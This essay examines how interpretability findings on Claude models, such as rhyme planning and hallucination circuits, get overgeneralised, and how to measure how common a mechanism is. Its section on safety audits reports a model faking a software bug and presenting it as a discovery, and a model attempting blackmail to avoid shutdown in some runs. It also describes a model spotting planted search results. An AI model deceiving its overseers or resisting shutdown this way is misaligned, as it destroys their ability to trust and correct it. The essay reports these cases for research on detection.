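The sentence about "each line", from the introduction's list of summaries of the ten case studies, conflicts most directly with the rest of the paper. Most of the other summaries are worded more carefully, describing the Dallas case as "a simple example", the medical case as "an example", and the jailbreak as "an attack". In the section on poems, Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "often" activates features for candidate rhymes. They give the "about half" figure in a note to that sentence, and it justifies "often" but not "each".

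The claim about parallel mechanisms is better supported because the researchers say which prompts they mean. The claim would be more informative if they also said how much a path must contribute to count, because a graph that records many small influences will nearly always contain more than one path.

In the closing discussion, the researchers also make some claims about scale. They found more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in one smaller model, which supports a difference between those two models, but establishing a trend would take more than two. They then write that the reuse of addition features in new contexts "appears to have emerged with model scale". The word "appears" makes this claim less confident, but their case study of addition still has no smaller model for comparison.

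The sentence about goals is about "models" and behaviour in general, but the two examples behind it are a rhyme and a sum. These are good evidence only that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work backwards from a target.

### A defence of the wider wording

Lindsey and colleagues state the limits of their findings openly. The note about existence proofs comes shortly after the word "routinely", so anyone who reads the whole introduction will see both. A paper with ten case studies needs a summary, and one that repeated every condition would be hard to read. Bold general claims can also be useful to other researchers because they are easier to test than a remark about a single couplet.

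Lindsey and colleagues also describe the generalisation they detect as "only a lower bound", because different features can serve the same function.

This is right for the prompts they compared, but it isn't evidence about prompts they never examined. It also doesn't support "each line", because a lower bound of about half is compatible with a true rate of 60%.

On balance, the charge that the researchers overclaimed is too strong, but the general disclaimer doesn't fully solve the problem because it doesn't identify the sentences it is meant to correct. A reader of "routinely" can't tell whether the word reflects an unpublished count or an impression. Replacing "routinely" with "sometimes" and "each line" with "some lines" would have made both sentences accurate without lengthening the summary.

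### A success rate next to the examples

Later in 2025, Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own internal activity. In one example, he recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the difference to the activity of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

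Lindsey also reports that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the best of the nine production models he tested, succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, the production models never claimed to detect a thought, so false alarms can't account for much of the 20%. Readers who saw only this example could overestimate how reliably the model reports its own states.

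Lindsey labels his main examples "intentionally cherry-picked" and explains that he chose the concepts and the injection strengths but didn't select among the model's responses. He concludes that the ability is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". For the 2026 version, he also changed the opening question from whether models "are aware of" their internal states to whether they "can introspect on" them. The new wording fits the evidence better, because a model can have an ability that shows up only a fifth of the time.

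The 20% figure covers only concepts that a researcher has inserted under favourable settings, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. It doesn't measure how often a model's everyday remarks about itself are accurate. The rate for other kinds of introspection could be higher. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Lindsey describes the experiments as "kind of on hard mode", partly because the models had never encountered such a task in training.

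### Counts and general claims in 2026

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses a method called the Jacobian lens. For a given point in the text, the lens lists the words that the model's internal activity makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The researchers argue that the representations behind these words work like a shared workspace for deliberate reasoning.

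The researchers usually follow an example with a count. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They then ran similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that matched the replacement on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

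This is close to the kind of count that was missing from the claim that used "routinely", although it comes from later models. Even if the 50 questions were a random sample of two-step questions, the 95% confidence interval for 70% would run from about 56% to 81%. A failed swap also doesn't prove that the model skipped the intermediate step, since the lens may have captured the concept poorly.

A count can also change the impression that a single case leaves. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) worked. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries, the category the published example came from, and poorly for numbers.

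The 2026 researchers also disclose some selection effects, but they don't give even a rough number like the 2025 paper's "quarter of prompts". They compared tasks that need the workspace with tasks that don't, and say they chose ones where the distinction was clear. They don't know how general the distinction is. They also write that the lens is typically readable in the layers that matter, but that they haven't measured this systematically.

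The title and main conclusions still refer to "language models", although the experiments mainly use Sonnet 4.5, with key results checked on two other Claude models. The researchers also describe rhyming in general terms, writing that the planned rhyme "constrains the words it chooses along the way". Their example is a couplet by Sonnet 4.5 that begins "The soldier marched into the night". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme. This is a useful second case of backward planning in a Claude model, but it is again a single poem.

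Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes informal updates. The August 2025 *Circuits Updates* include a short case study of how a persona changes an assistant's response. The team asks readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and it repeats the request in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. In Nanda's terms, this request hedges the claims without narrowing them.

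### Selected transcripts in safety audits

Anthropic also uses internal evidence from individual transcripts when it assesses the safety of its models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents six scenarios from these audits. One also appears in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 to report the model's abilities and risks. In that scenario, an auditing program gave the model invented search results about Anthropic, and the model left them out of its answer without comment. While the model read the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

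Four more scenarios come from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a software bug, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed its approach, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that hinted at deception.

The researchers limit their conclusion carefully, writing that "for the cases we have examined", the lens often makes silent strategic reasoning visible. They don't claim that it would reveal all misaligned reasoning, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the workspace. But they don't report how many transcripts they considered before choosing these six, so "often" describes a selected group. The cases show that the lens can reveal hidden reasoning in an audit, but not how often it would miss it.

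The researchers did count outcomes for the sixth scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", which seemed to reflect a suspicion that the scenario was a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). They publish an excerpt from a run that ended in blackmail, but also state that the model still declined in the large majority of runs. The 180 runs were 30 attempts at each of six prompts for the same scenario, so the 7% can't be applied to other situations in which a model might misbehave.

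### One sentence at three strengths

In the March 2025 paper, Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". The table lists two narrower versions of this claim, then the original.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| On one question about Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a representation of Texas to reach its answer | Interventions on that prompt that change the answer as predicted |
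| On most questions about the capital of the state containing a given US city, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of the state | The same interventions on a random sample of cities, with a threshold for success fixed in advance and control swaps of unrelated features |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely uses several intermediate steps | A random sample of the prompts people give the model, a definition of a step, a test that works on most of those prompts, and a number for "routinely" |

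The paper already has the evidence for the first version, but the second would need a modest experiment. With 50 randomly chosen cities, 33 successes would put the whole 95% confidence interval above 50%. The method could miss some cases, because misses only lower the count, but the control swaps would have to fail nearly every time.

The third version is much harder to support, because a method that gives readable graphs on only a quarter of prompts can't establish what happens on the rest.

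## How announcements, press and readers widen the claims

On the day Lindsey and colleagues published their study, Anthropic published a much shorter announcement for the general public, and many people discussed the research without reading much beyond it. In a Hacker News thread about the announcement, co-author Chris Olah wrote that the two papers together run to 150 pages and that it was understandable for most commenters to focus on the shorter post. One commenter had "only skimmed" the paper but predicted that it would become a classic.

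The announcement's wording therefore mattered a lot. Two of the study's claims, that Claude plans its rhymes and that a misfiring circuit can make it hallucinate, show how wording can change between a paper and its readers.

### The rhyme claim in the announcement

Anthropic lists three findings near the top of the announcement. Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and "on occasion" it gives an argument designed to agree with the user. The finding about planning has no such qualifier: "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The next sentence explains that the evidence comes from poetry, but nothing suggests that the evidence covers only some poems.

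Lindsey and colleagues suitably use the word "often" in the paper's section on poems. The announcement leaves it out, but they had already done so in the paper's introduction, where they summarise the case as "the model plans its outputs ahead of time when writing lines of poetry".

The announcement widened the claim in other ways. It names Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model under study but then mostly refers to "Claude", the name of a family of models. It also describes the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", while the paper calls its cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Both descriptions can be true, since a couplet can be a typical poem even if the mechanism behind it is unusual. But someone who read only the announcement would have no reason to suspect that the researchers had selected their examples.

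In the announcement's paragraph on limitations, Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on a simple prompt, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to understand each circuit. These limitations concern how well the method explains a given prompt. The paragraph leaves out the two figures that bear on frequency: a quarter of the prompts gave satisfying insight, and half of the poems had planned words. A reader could accept all these limitations and still believe that Claude plans the rhyme in every poem it writes.

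### The rhyme claim in the press

Time magazine published the most careful account of the poem. In *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo describes a single couplet, in the past tense. He then asks how much further such models might be able to plan, which leaves the question of generality open. However, he refers to the model only as Claude, without giving its full name.

Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, names the model and limits the claim about planning to certain kinds of tasks. But he also writes that the team had resolved key questions about how "Claude, and probably most other LLMs" work. His "probably" signals that the extension to other models is a guess, but the study he was describing had examined only one production model in depth.

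The headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* adds that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". Like the announcement, it qualifies the claim about lying but not the one about planning. In the article, co-author Joshua Batson also widens the claim about planning. "This is probably happening all over the place," he says, adding that he would have guessed as much before the research.

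Companies and newsletters also covered the study. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* opens by stating without qualification that Claude thinks ahead to make its poetry rhyme, but later restores the word "often". The Digital Speaker's *AI Just Got a Brain Scan* makes the broadest claim, telling business leaders that AI plans its responses in advance.

| Account | Wording of the rhyme claim | What still limits it |
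|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, main text | The model "often activates" features for candidate rhymes | "Often", with "about half" in a note |
| Anthropic's announcement | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" | The next sentence mentions poetry |
| Perrigo | "they observed Claude planning ahead" | Past tense and one couplet |
| Kahn | Claude learns "some longer-range planning" | "certain kinds of tasks" |
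| IBM | "Claude often picks rhyming words in advance" | "Often", and poetry |
| VentureBeat | Models "plan ahead when writing poetry" | Poetry |
| The Digital Speaker | "AI plans responses in advance" | Nothing |

These accounts show that a claim can lose its limits one at a time. "About half" disappears first, then "often", then the model version, then the mention of Claude, and finally the restriction to poetry. The accounts are not a random sample of the coverage, so they can't show how often writers widen a claim.

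Most of the accounts mention some limits, but largely the ones in the announcement. Perrigo and VentureBeat both quote its sentence about capturing only a fraction of the computation. Kahn goes further and explains that the method can't capture attention, which Anthropic's limitations paragraph doesn't mention. Perrigo, Kahn, VentureBeat and IBM all omit the figure of about half and the warning that the cases are a biased sample. Journalists with a day to cover 150 pages can reasonably rely on a company's own list of limitations, so a limit missing from that list is unlikely to reach the public.

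### The hallucination claim

The hallucination claim started out more carefully hedged. In the announcement, Anthropic writes that misfires of the known-answer circuit "can occur" when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and that they "sometimes" happen without any intervention. Both statements are true even if such misfires are a rare cause of hallucination.

The announcement doesn't mention that the paper traces only one natural case. In that case, the model credits Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, and the researchers introduce their explanation with "perhaps". The announcement also says the researchers could make the model claim "quite consistently" that the unknown Michael Batkin plays chess. In the paper, the same kind of intervention makes the model name "a seemingly random" sport, with chess as one example. The results could come from different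 versions of the experiment, but only the announcement makes the effect sound predictable.

Anthropic first gives a general reason why language models sometimes hallucinate, which is that training rewards a model for always guessing the next word. It then describes the circuit in Claude as part of how the model avoids guessing. A shorter version can easily merge the two. VentureBeat reports that the research "explains why language models hallucinate", which turns one possible cause in one model into the explanation for all of them. A few sentences later, VentureBeat more carefully reports that hallucinations "can occur" when the circuit misfires.

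IBM keeps the claim narrow by introducing the finding with "in one case" and writing that the known-entity circuits overrode the refusal "sometimes incorrectly". It is less accurate about the experiment, saying that the researchers injected "subtle signals" of familiarity to make the model hallucinate about Batkin, when in fact the interventions had to be very strong. Perrigo doesn't mention hallucination, and Kahn says only that such research may help reduce it.

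Anthropic writes that "refusal to answer is the default behavior" in Claude. A reader on Hacker News objected that Claude never told him it didn't know something, even when it clearly had no idea. He had taken "default" to mean "usual", but in the paper it means that the refusal circuit is on unless something switches it off. A model with this circuit could still answer nearly every question if most of them were about familiar things.

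Another reader replied by quoting the passage about misfires. The passage shows how Claude could fail to admit ignorance, but not whether such failures are common enough to explain the first reader's experience. His "never" was a prevalence claim based on the conversations he remembered.

### Researchers as readers and speakers

Specialists widen the claims too, even though they know the limits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from the spring of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that researchers can already see how a model reasons, and gives as an example "how it plans ahead for rhymes when writing poetry". "It" refers to an unnamed "model", and "how" presupposes that the model plans. He does acknowledge in the same sentence that his company has found only a small number of circuits, and he expects there to be millions.

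In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen said that "now we definitely know" that language models don't consider only the next token. This is a fair answer to people who think that training on next-token prediction rules out planning, because one sound counterexample is enough to refute that view. But a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku can't establish the claim for language models in general. When a host asked about the cosine case in other kinds of model, Ameisen replied that the team hadn't looked yet.

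Elsewhere in the interview, he explains the difference between existence and prevalence well. A graph shows what a model did on one prompt. He compares this to learning why a car stalled on a hill after the driver changed gear badly. Someone might instead want to know how a combustion engine works at all, and he says that this broader understanding still needs work.

Later research accounts of the rhyme result vary in accuracy. Nainani and colleagues, who tested the carrot prompt on Gemma-2-2B, describe poem generation as a task on which Claude 3.5 Haiku "was previously shown to plan". This is accurate for the carrot couplet, but readers who don't know about the couplet will take planning to be a trait of the model. Jacopin is more precise and correctly notes that the original position test used one poem. The project report on Manifund, mentioned earlier, understates the evidence by reducing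 it to a single prompt. All three accounts come from people working on closely related questions, so they are little evidence of how papers in other fields cite the result.

Forum readers sometimes extend a finding to other behaviours. On the Alignment Forum, where Anthropic also posted the announcement, one commenter suggested that faked reasoning is a special case of planning ahead. In the poem, Claude chooses the last word and writes towards it, and in the cosine problem it starts from the answer and invents steps that lead there. The comparison is good, and Lindsey and colleagues make a similar one in their paper. But Claude chooses its own target in the poem, whereas the user supplies it in the cosine problem, and nobody has shown that the two cases share a mechanism.

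On LessWrong, Strizhov went further and wondered whether this kind of planning might be a core capability behind multi-step reasoning. He proposed testing this by checking how often similar circuits appear in tasks that require such reasoning. This is a sensible way to widen a claim, because he presents it as a conjecture and says what someone would have to count.

### Why the limits disappear

"Claude plans ahead" is a generic sentence, since it states a general trait without saying how often or where it applies. Such a sentence can be true even when the trait is very rare. Most people would agree that mosquitoes carry malaria, although the great majority of mosquitoes don't. Similarly, a poem that Claude wrote without planning would not clearly refute "Claude plans ahead", so a writer can defend the sentence even though many readers will take it to mean that Claude usually does.

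*Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) analysed the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 articles from 11 psychology journals and found that 89% used at least one generic sentence to describe their results. Studies with small samples used generic sentences about as much as studies with large ones, so readers could infer little from the wording about the strength of the evidence. Generic sentences were also more common in the short highlights than in the longer abstracts.

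The same team then ran three experiments, with 1,578 participants in total, comparing generic and non-generic wordings of findings. Readers judged the generic versions more important and more generalisable. So a writer who wants a finding to sound important has a reason to leave out its limits, even without meaning to mislead anyone. The experiments used findings from psychology, so the size of the effect may differ for findings about AI.

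Two summaries of the Anthropic study by the education company DeepLearning.AI fit the link between length and hedging. The longer one, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, says that the researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses to "specific prompts" and that the model "appeared to" take reasoning steps. It adds "presumably" when it extends the finding to other models, and it doesn't discuss the poem. The shorter one, *Language model mysteries revealed*, covers the whole study in one paragraph and says that "Claude plans ahead when writing poetry". It does mention one limit, that the methods capture only part of the computation.

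AI summaries may strip out more of the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it drew a broader conclusion than the original, for example by turning a result about the people in a study into one about people in general. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

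They also compared AI summaries with summaries written by people. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, not of rates, so if 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55% of AI summaries would. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better or worse. Still, anyone who asks a chatbot about the rhyme result could get a claim that has been widened twice, first in the announcement or the press and again in the summary.

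### What readers already believed

An existence proof doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs, and readers tend to assume a frequency that fits what they already believed. For example, demonstrations of bad behaviour in AI systems often need an elaborate set-up to produce the behaviour at all. Readers who already expect AI to be dangerous treat such a demonstration as an example of a likely future, while those who don't find the set-up too artificial to worry about. The experiment may support neither reaction, because it was designed to show only that the behaviour is possible.

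Reactions to the rhyme result follow a similar pattern. Batson had already suspected that models think ahead in various contexts, and after one compelling example he thought it was "probably happening all over the place". Ameisen could imagine a model doing everything without such a plan, and he called the result "a pretty big update".

A sceptic on Hacker News argued that a language model can't plan because it has nowhere to put a plan and no memory after it produces a token. This prior belief led the sceptic to accept less than the evidence supports. The carrot couplet is a counterexample, because the model held candidate rhymes at the newline and its later steps could draw on them.

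Batson's prior beliefs came from years of work on language models, and it would be odd to ignore them. Such beliefs become a problem when a reader can't tell which part of a statement comes from the experiment and which from the expert's expectations. Batson separates the two in his interview, but the distinction is missing from the short quotation about "all over the place".

### When an early find is a good guide

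People who read "Claude planned this rhyme" as "Claude often plans its rhymes" have a reasonable defence. If a mechanism were very rare, researchers would have been lucky to come across it so soon, so finding it early is some evidence that it is common.

Suppose researchers decide to look for one particular mechanism, choose a prompt at random, and find it at the first attempt. Suppose also that they began with no idea of its frequency, so that every rate between 0% and 100% seemed equally likely. The probability that the true rate is below some value $x$ is then

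$$P(p < x) = x^2$$

The rate has only a 1% chance of being below 10% and a 25% chance of being below half. The best single estimate is two thirds. This is much more informative than the confidence interval for one success, which started at 2.5%, but the extra information comes from the assumption about the starting point. The estimate also depends on how many prompts were tried. If the first nine had shown nothing and the tenth had shown the mechanism, it would fall to about 17%.

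The argument works fairly well for rhymes. The researchers expected improvisation rather than planning, so they are unlikely to have picked the carrot couplet because they thought it would show a plan. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many poems they tried before this one, but their detection rate of about half suggests that planning is at least not rare in Claude 3.5 Haiku's poems. A reader who inferred from the single couplet that the model often plans is probably right.

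It works less well when researchers are open to finding anything interesting. If a model has one mechanism that operates on half of all prompts and 500 others that each operate on 1%, an average prompt activates 5.5 mechanisms, 5 of them rare. A team that picks one of the active mechanisms to write about, without favouring the common one, will choose a rare one about ten times out of eleven. At least one rare mechanism is almost certain to be active on a given prompt, even though each is individually unlikely to be. If Amodei is right that a model contains millions of circuits, this could apply to many surprising discoveries.

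The inference also applies only to the kind of prompt the researchers searched. Finding the mechanism early in a search of couplets suggests that it is common in couplets, but not that it is common in emails or computer code, so the finding can't support the claim that AI plans its responses in advance. It also doesn't show that other models do the same. For rhymes, the evidence on Kahn's guess about "most other LLMs" is mixed. All 23 models tested by Maar and colleagues passed a loose test of planning, but Gemma-2-2B seems to have improvised its answer to the same carrot prompt.

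The argument is weak for hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues had already worked out how a familiar name can hold back a refusal when they looked at the Karpathy question, which was also about a named person. They didn't sample from hallucinations in general, which also include invented quotations, wrong dates and faulty summaries of documents, and they don't report how many other hallucinations they examined. An early success in a search designed around one explanation is good evidence that the explanation can be right, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how many hallucinations the explanation covers.

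## How to measure how common a mechanism is

Finding a mechanism early is evidence of how common it is only if we make assumptions about how the researchers searched. A prevalence study needs fewer assumptions because it counts how often the mechanism occurs. The original study's "about half" is still the only direct figure for rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so rhyme planning is a useful example of what a proper count would involve.

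### From a question to a count

The researchers first have to specify the population of prompts. "Couplets" is too vague, because a model might plan more in a nursery rhyme than in a verse about tax law. They could use the first lines of every couplet in a published anthology, or every request for rhyming verse that users sent in a given month. These populations could give different rates, and a company that wants to know what its users get should choose the second. The researchers then draw prompts at random from the chosen population, so that the result also applies to the prompts they didn't test.

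Researchers fix a causal criterion before seeing any results. For example, they might count a couplet as planned if suppressing the candidate rhyme words at the newline, at a fixed strength, changes the last word in most of 20 samples, while suppressing random features at the same strength does not.

The rate researchers measure can depend on which criterion they choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy model in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. If researchers remove A, B still produces the right output, so A looks unnecessary on every prompt. If they remove B, A produces the right output alone, so A looks sufficient on every prompt. A team testing for necessity could report a rate of 0% for A, while a team testing for sufficiency could report 100%. A third test, switching A on when the input is off, changes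 the output, which shows that A has an influence. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

Finally, the researchers report every prompt they drew, including those with unreadable graphs. They can count an unreadable graph as "not found", as long as they later correct for missed cases. If they drop it, they are again counting only the mechanisms that are easy to read.

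### How many prompts, and how to correct the result

If the detection rate is $d$ and the researchers want a 95% margin of error of $e$, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, d(1-d)}{e^2}$$

prompts. For a rate near one half and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 385. Halving the margin would take four times as many. These have to be separate prompts, since 385 samples of one poem would still be one poem.

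Suppose the test flags 50% of the 385 couplets. The researchers also know that it catches 70% of the couplets in which the model plans and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Solving the earlier formula for detection rates gives the true share:

$$p = \frac{d-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.50-0.05}{0.70-0.05} \approx 69\%$$

The correction also widens the margin. A detection rate between 45% and 55% becomes a true share between 62% and 77%.

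That range treats the 70% as exact, but it would be an estimate. If the test caught 35 of 50 couplets known to involve planning, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The true share could then be from 58% to 90%, even with no uncertainty about the 50% detection rate. In this example, the researchers would learn more by adding known cases than by adding random prompts.

### Finding out how often the test is wrong

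Cases where the mechanism is known to be present are hard to get because nobody knows for certain what a model does internally. Researchers could look for them with a second method, such as activation patching, or reread the graphs in which the first method found nothing. Either check can lead them to overestimate how often the first method finds the mechanism when it is present. For example, a person who rereads a graph can find a feature that someone overlooked, but not one that the transcoder never captured.

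False alarms are easier to study because researchers can use randomised copies of a network as controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 such copies. Using 1,000 sentences from film reviews, the researchers trained probes to tell whether a review was positive. The probes on the real BERT beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies.

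The other layers can still contain information about grammar. Much of it is already present in the model's initial representation of each word, and it survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing would wrongly count this information as something the model computed.

Such controls can take little compute. Twenty random copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or randomise just one part of the network.

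For rhyme planning, though, a random network would probably underestimate the false-alarm rate. It doesn't write poems, so it can't reproduce the most likely mistake, which is to count "rabbit" as a planned rhyme when it is active only because the poem is about a carrot. A useful extra control would be to have the real model continue the same first lines in prose, where there is no rhyme to plan, and measure how often the test still flags planning.

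### Annotating hundreds of graphs

At one to two hours per graph, annotating 385 graphs by hand would take 385 to 770 hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, from August 2026, describes how a language model can do this work. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text examples and the words the feature promotes, then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest and cleans up the groups. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a dense one, so 385 graphs would cost about $20 to $230.

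The researchers checked the automatic groups against 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated. GPT-5 mini, which had also made the automatic groups, read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It picked correctly 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size. Two other models were tested on larger automatic groups and also did better on them than on the human ones. This shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but a coherent group could still fail to match a step that Gemma-2-2B used.

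A second check comes closer to a prevalence study. The researchers wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, covering the 50 US states and 50 other countries, and the pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. A person found the features in the graph for two of the remaining three questions, and they were missing from the pruned graph for the third. Setting the group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely. The intermediate step therefore seems to matter in Gemma-2-2B for many questions besides the Dallas one.

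Still, 97% is a detection rate for one sentence template. It doesn't measure how often the model would have failed without the intermediate place, and it doesn't cover two-step questions about songs or spouses.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026; first released in November 2025) label features by testing them on new prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probes that resemble the original prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on "is" and looks like a feature for that word. Across the probes, it is active on whichever word comes just before "capital", so Birardi and Paulo label it as promoting "capital". Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles and group those with the same role and name.

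They tested the groups by swapping one entity for another, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B then produced the start of the new answer. They compared the groups with random features, matched for number and layer, and with the graph's most influential features, matched for total influence.

| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
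|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The automatic labels clearly pick out features that matter, and they did about as well as human labels. When the target was always Austin, the automatic groups worked for 40 of the 49 other states and the human groups for 38. Birardi and Paulo settled their labelling rules on pilot graphs and froze them before the main run, as a prevalence study should.

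The 72.8% figure is based on the best result for each swap, after the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. Using the same combination and strength for every swap would have given a lower figure. Some combinations also boosted the new answer directly, which can work whether or not the model normally uses an intermediate step. The figure therefore isn't the share of questions that the model answers by way of the state. The 2,450 swaps also come from only 50 graphs, so they carry less information than 2,450 independent prompts would.

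### Graphs of whole replies and conversations

An attribution graph usually explains one token, but many safety questions concern a whole reply. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. As a side analysis, they picked up to ten distinctive words in each reply, computed a graph for each word, and merged the graphs. They then matched concepts across replies to build one graph per model.

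The study analysed 20 replies from three small models, chosen for their high scores on inattention, which means missing signs of distress. It included no attentive replies for comparison, so a pattern common in these 20 could be just as common in attentive ones. The researchers had no transcoders for one model, so they used a related model as a stand-in. They correctly call the merged graphs "descriptive" and say that the graphs don't show causal mechanisms.

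The main part of the same paper shows that a causal test on many prompts doesn't always need graphs. Goel and colleagues identified a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then removed it while the model replied to 646 Reddit posts. Explicit refusals by Phi-4-mini fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, whereas removing a random direction reduced them only to 17.2%.

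Those rates apply to an unusual set of posts, because the researchers included every post the model had refused to engage with and an equal number it had engaged with. When the unmodified model responded to the same posts again, it refused only 35% of them instead of half. Some of the first refusals had evidently happened by chance, so choosing posts by their outcome made refusal look more stable than it was.

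Long conversations are also a problem, because a graph grows with every token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train sparse autoencoders on the model's average activity over a whole turn, so a graph needs a set of nodes for each turn instead of each token. This could make it feasible to count mechanisms across much more of the model's ordinary use, but averaging removes detail about individual tokens. The method would therefore be a poor way to find a rhyme stored at a newline, though it might reveal that a reply is confidently wrong.

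### Screening a thousand graphs for two

Automated annotation also makes it easy to search for striking cases. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports two cases, chosen by reading the ten graphs that GPT-5.4 scored as most interesting out of 1,000 annotated graphs of Wikipedia sentences. One is the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and the model may have been planning to name a river.

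The researchers report that this example was one of two published cases from 1,000 graphs. Without those totals, a reader might think that such planning is common in ordinary text. We still can't conclude that 0.2% of the graphs are interesting, because nobody read the 990 that the judge passed over. Reading a random 100 of those would give an estimate. If five were interesting, the estimate would be about 50 among the 990.

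The researchers chose the 1,000 Wikipedia sentences by keeping only places where the model correctly predicted the next word without being too sure of it, and they excluded words such as "the". Only a few percent of the candidates passed, so the sentences were not a random sample of Wikipedia. These filters make sense for a search, but a rate from these graphs would apply only to text that passes them.

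Der and colleagues state that they browsed 316,000 held-out turns and chose examples that illustrated their point, so the examples are no guide to frequency. The 316,000 figure is also weak evidence that such examples are rare, because they don't report how many turns they looked at before stopping.

### Sorting graphs by their shape

A classifier could remove the need to read most graphs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones by the shape of their graphs. They computed graphs for the reasoning steps of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the classifier on numbers summarising each graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

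The table gives the percent chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on true/false logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

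The classifier did well on the task it was trained on, especially arithmetic, and usually much worse on the others. On word problems, a simple score based on the model's output reached 62.6, and the classifier trained on arithmetic did worse than that. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance. Anyone using such a classifier to count mechanisms would therefore have to recheck its error rates for each new prompt population.

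The logic task also shows why rare events are hard to count. Only 0.2% of its steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of them, the classifier also had to flag 79% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag 19 of the 20 errors along with about 7,900 correct steps.

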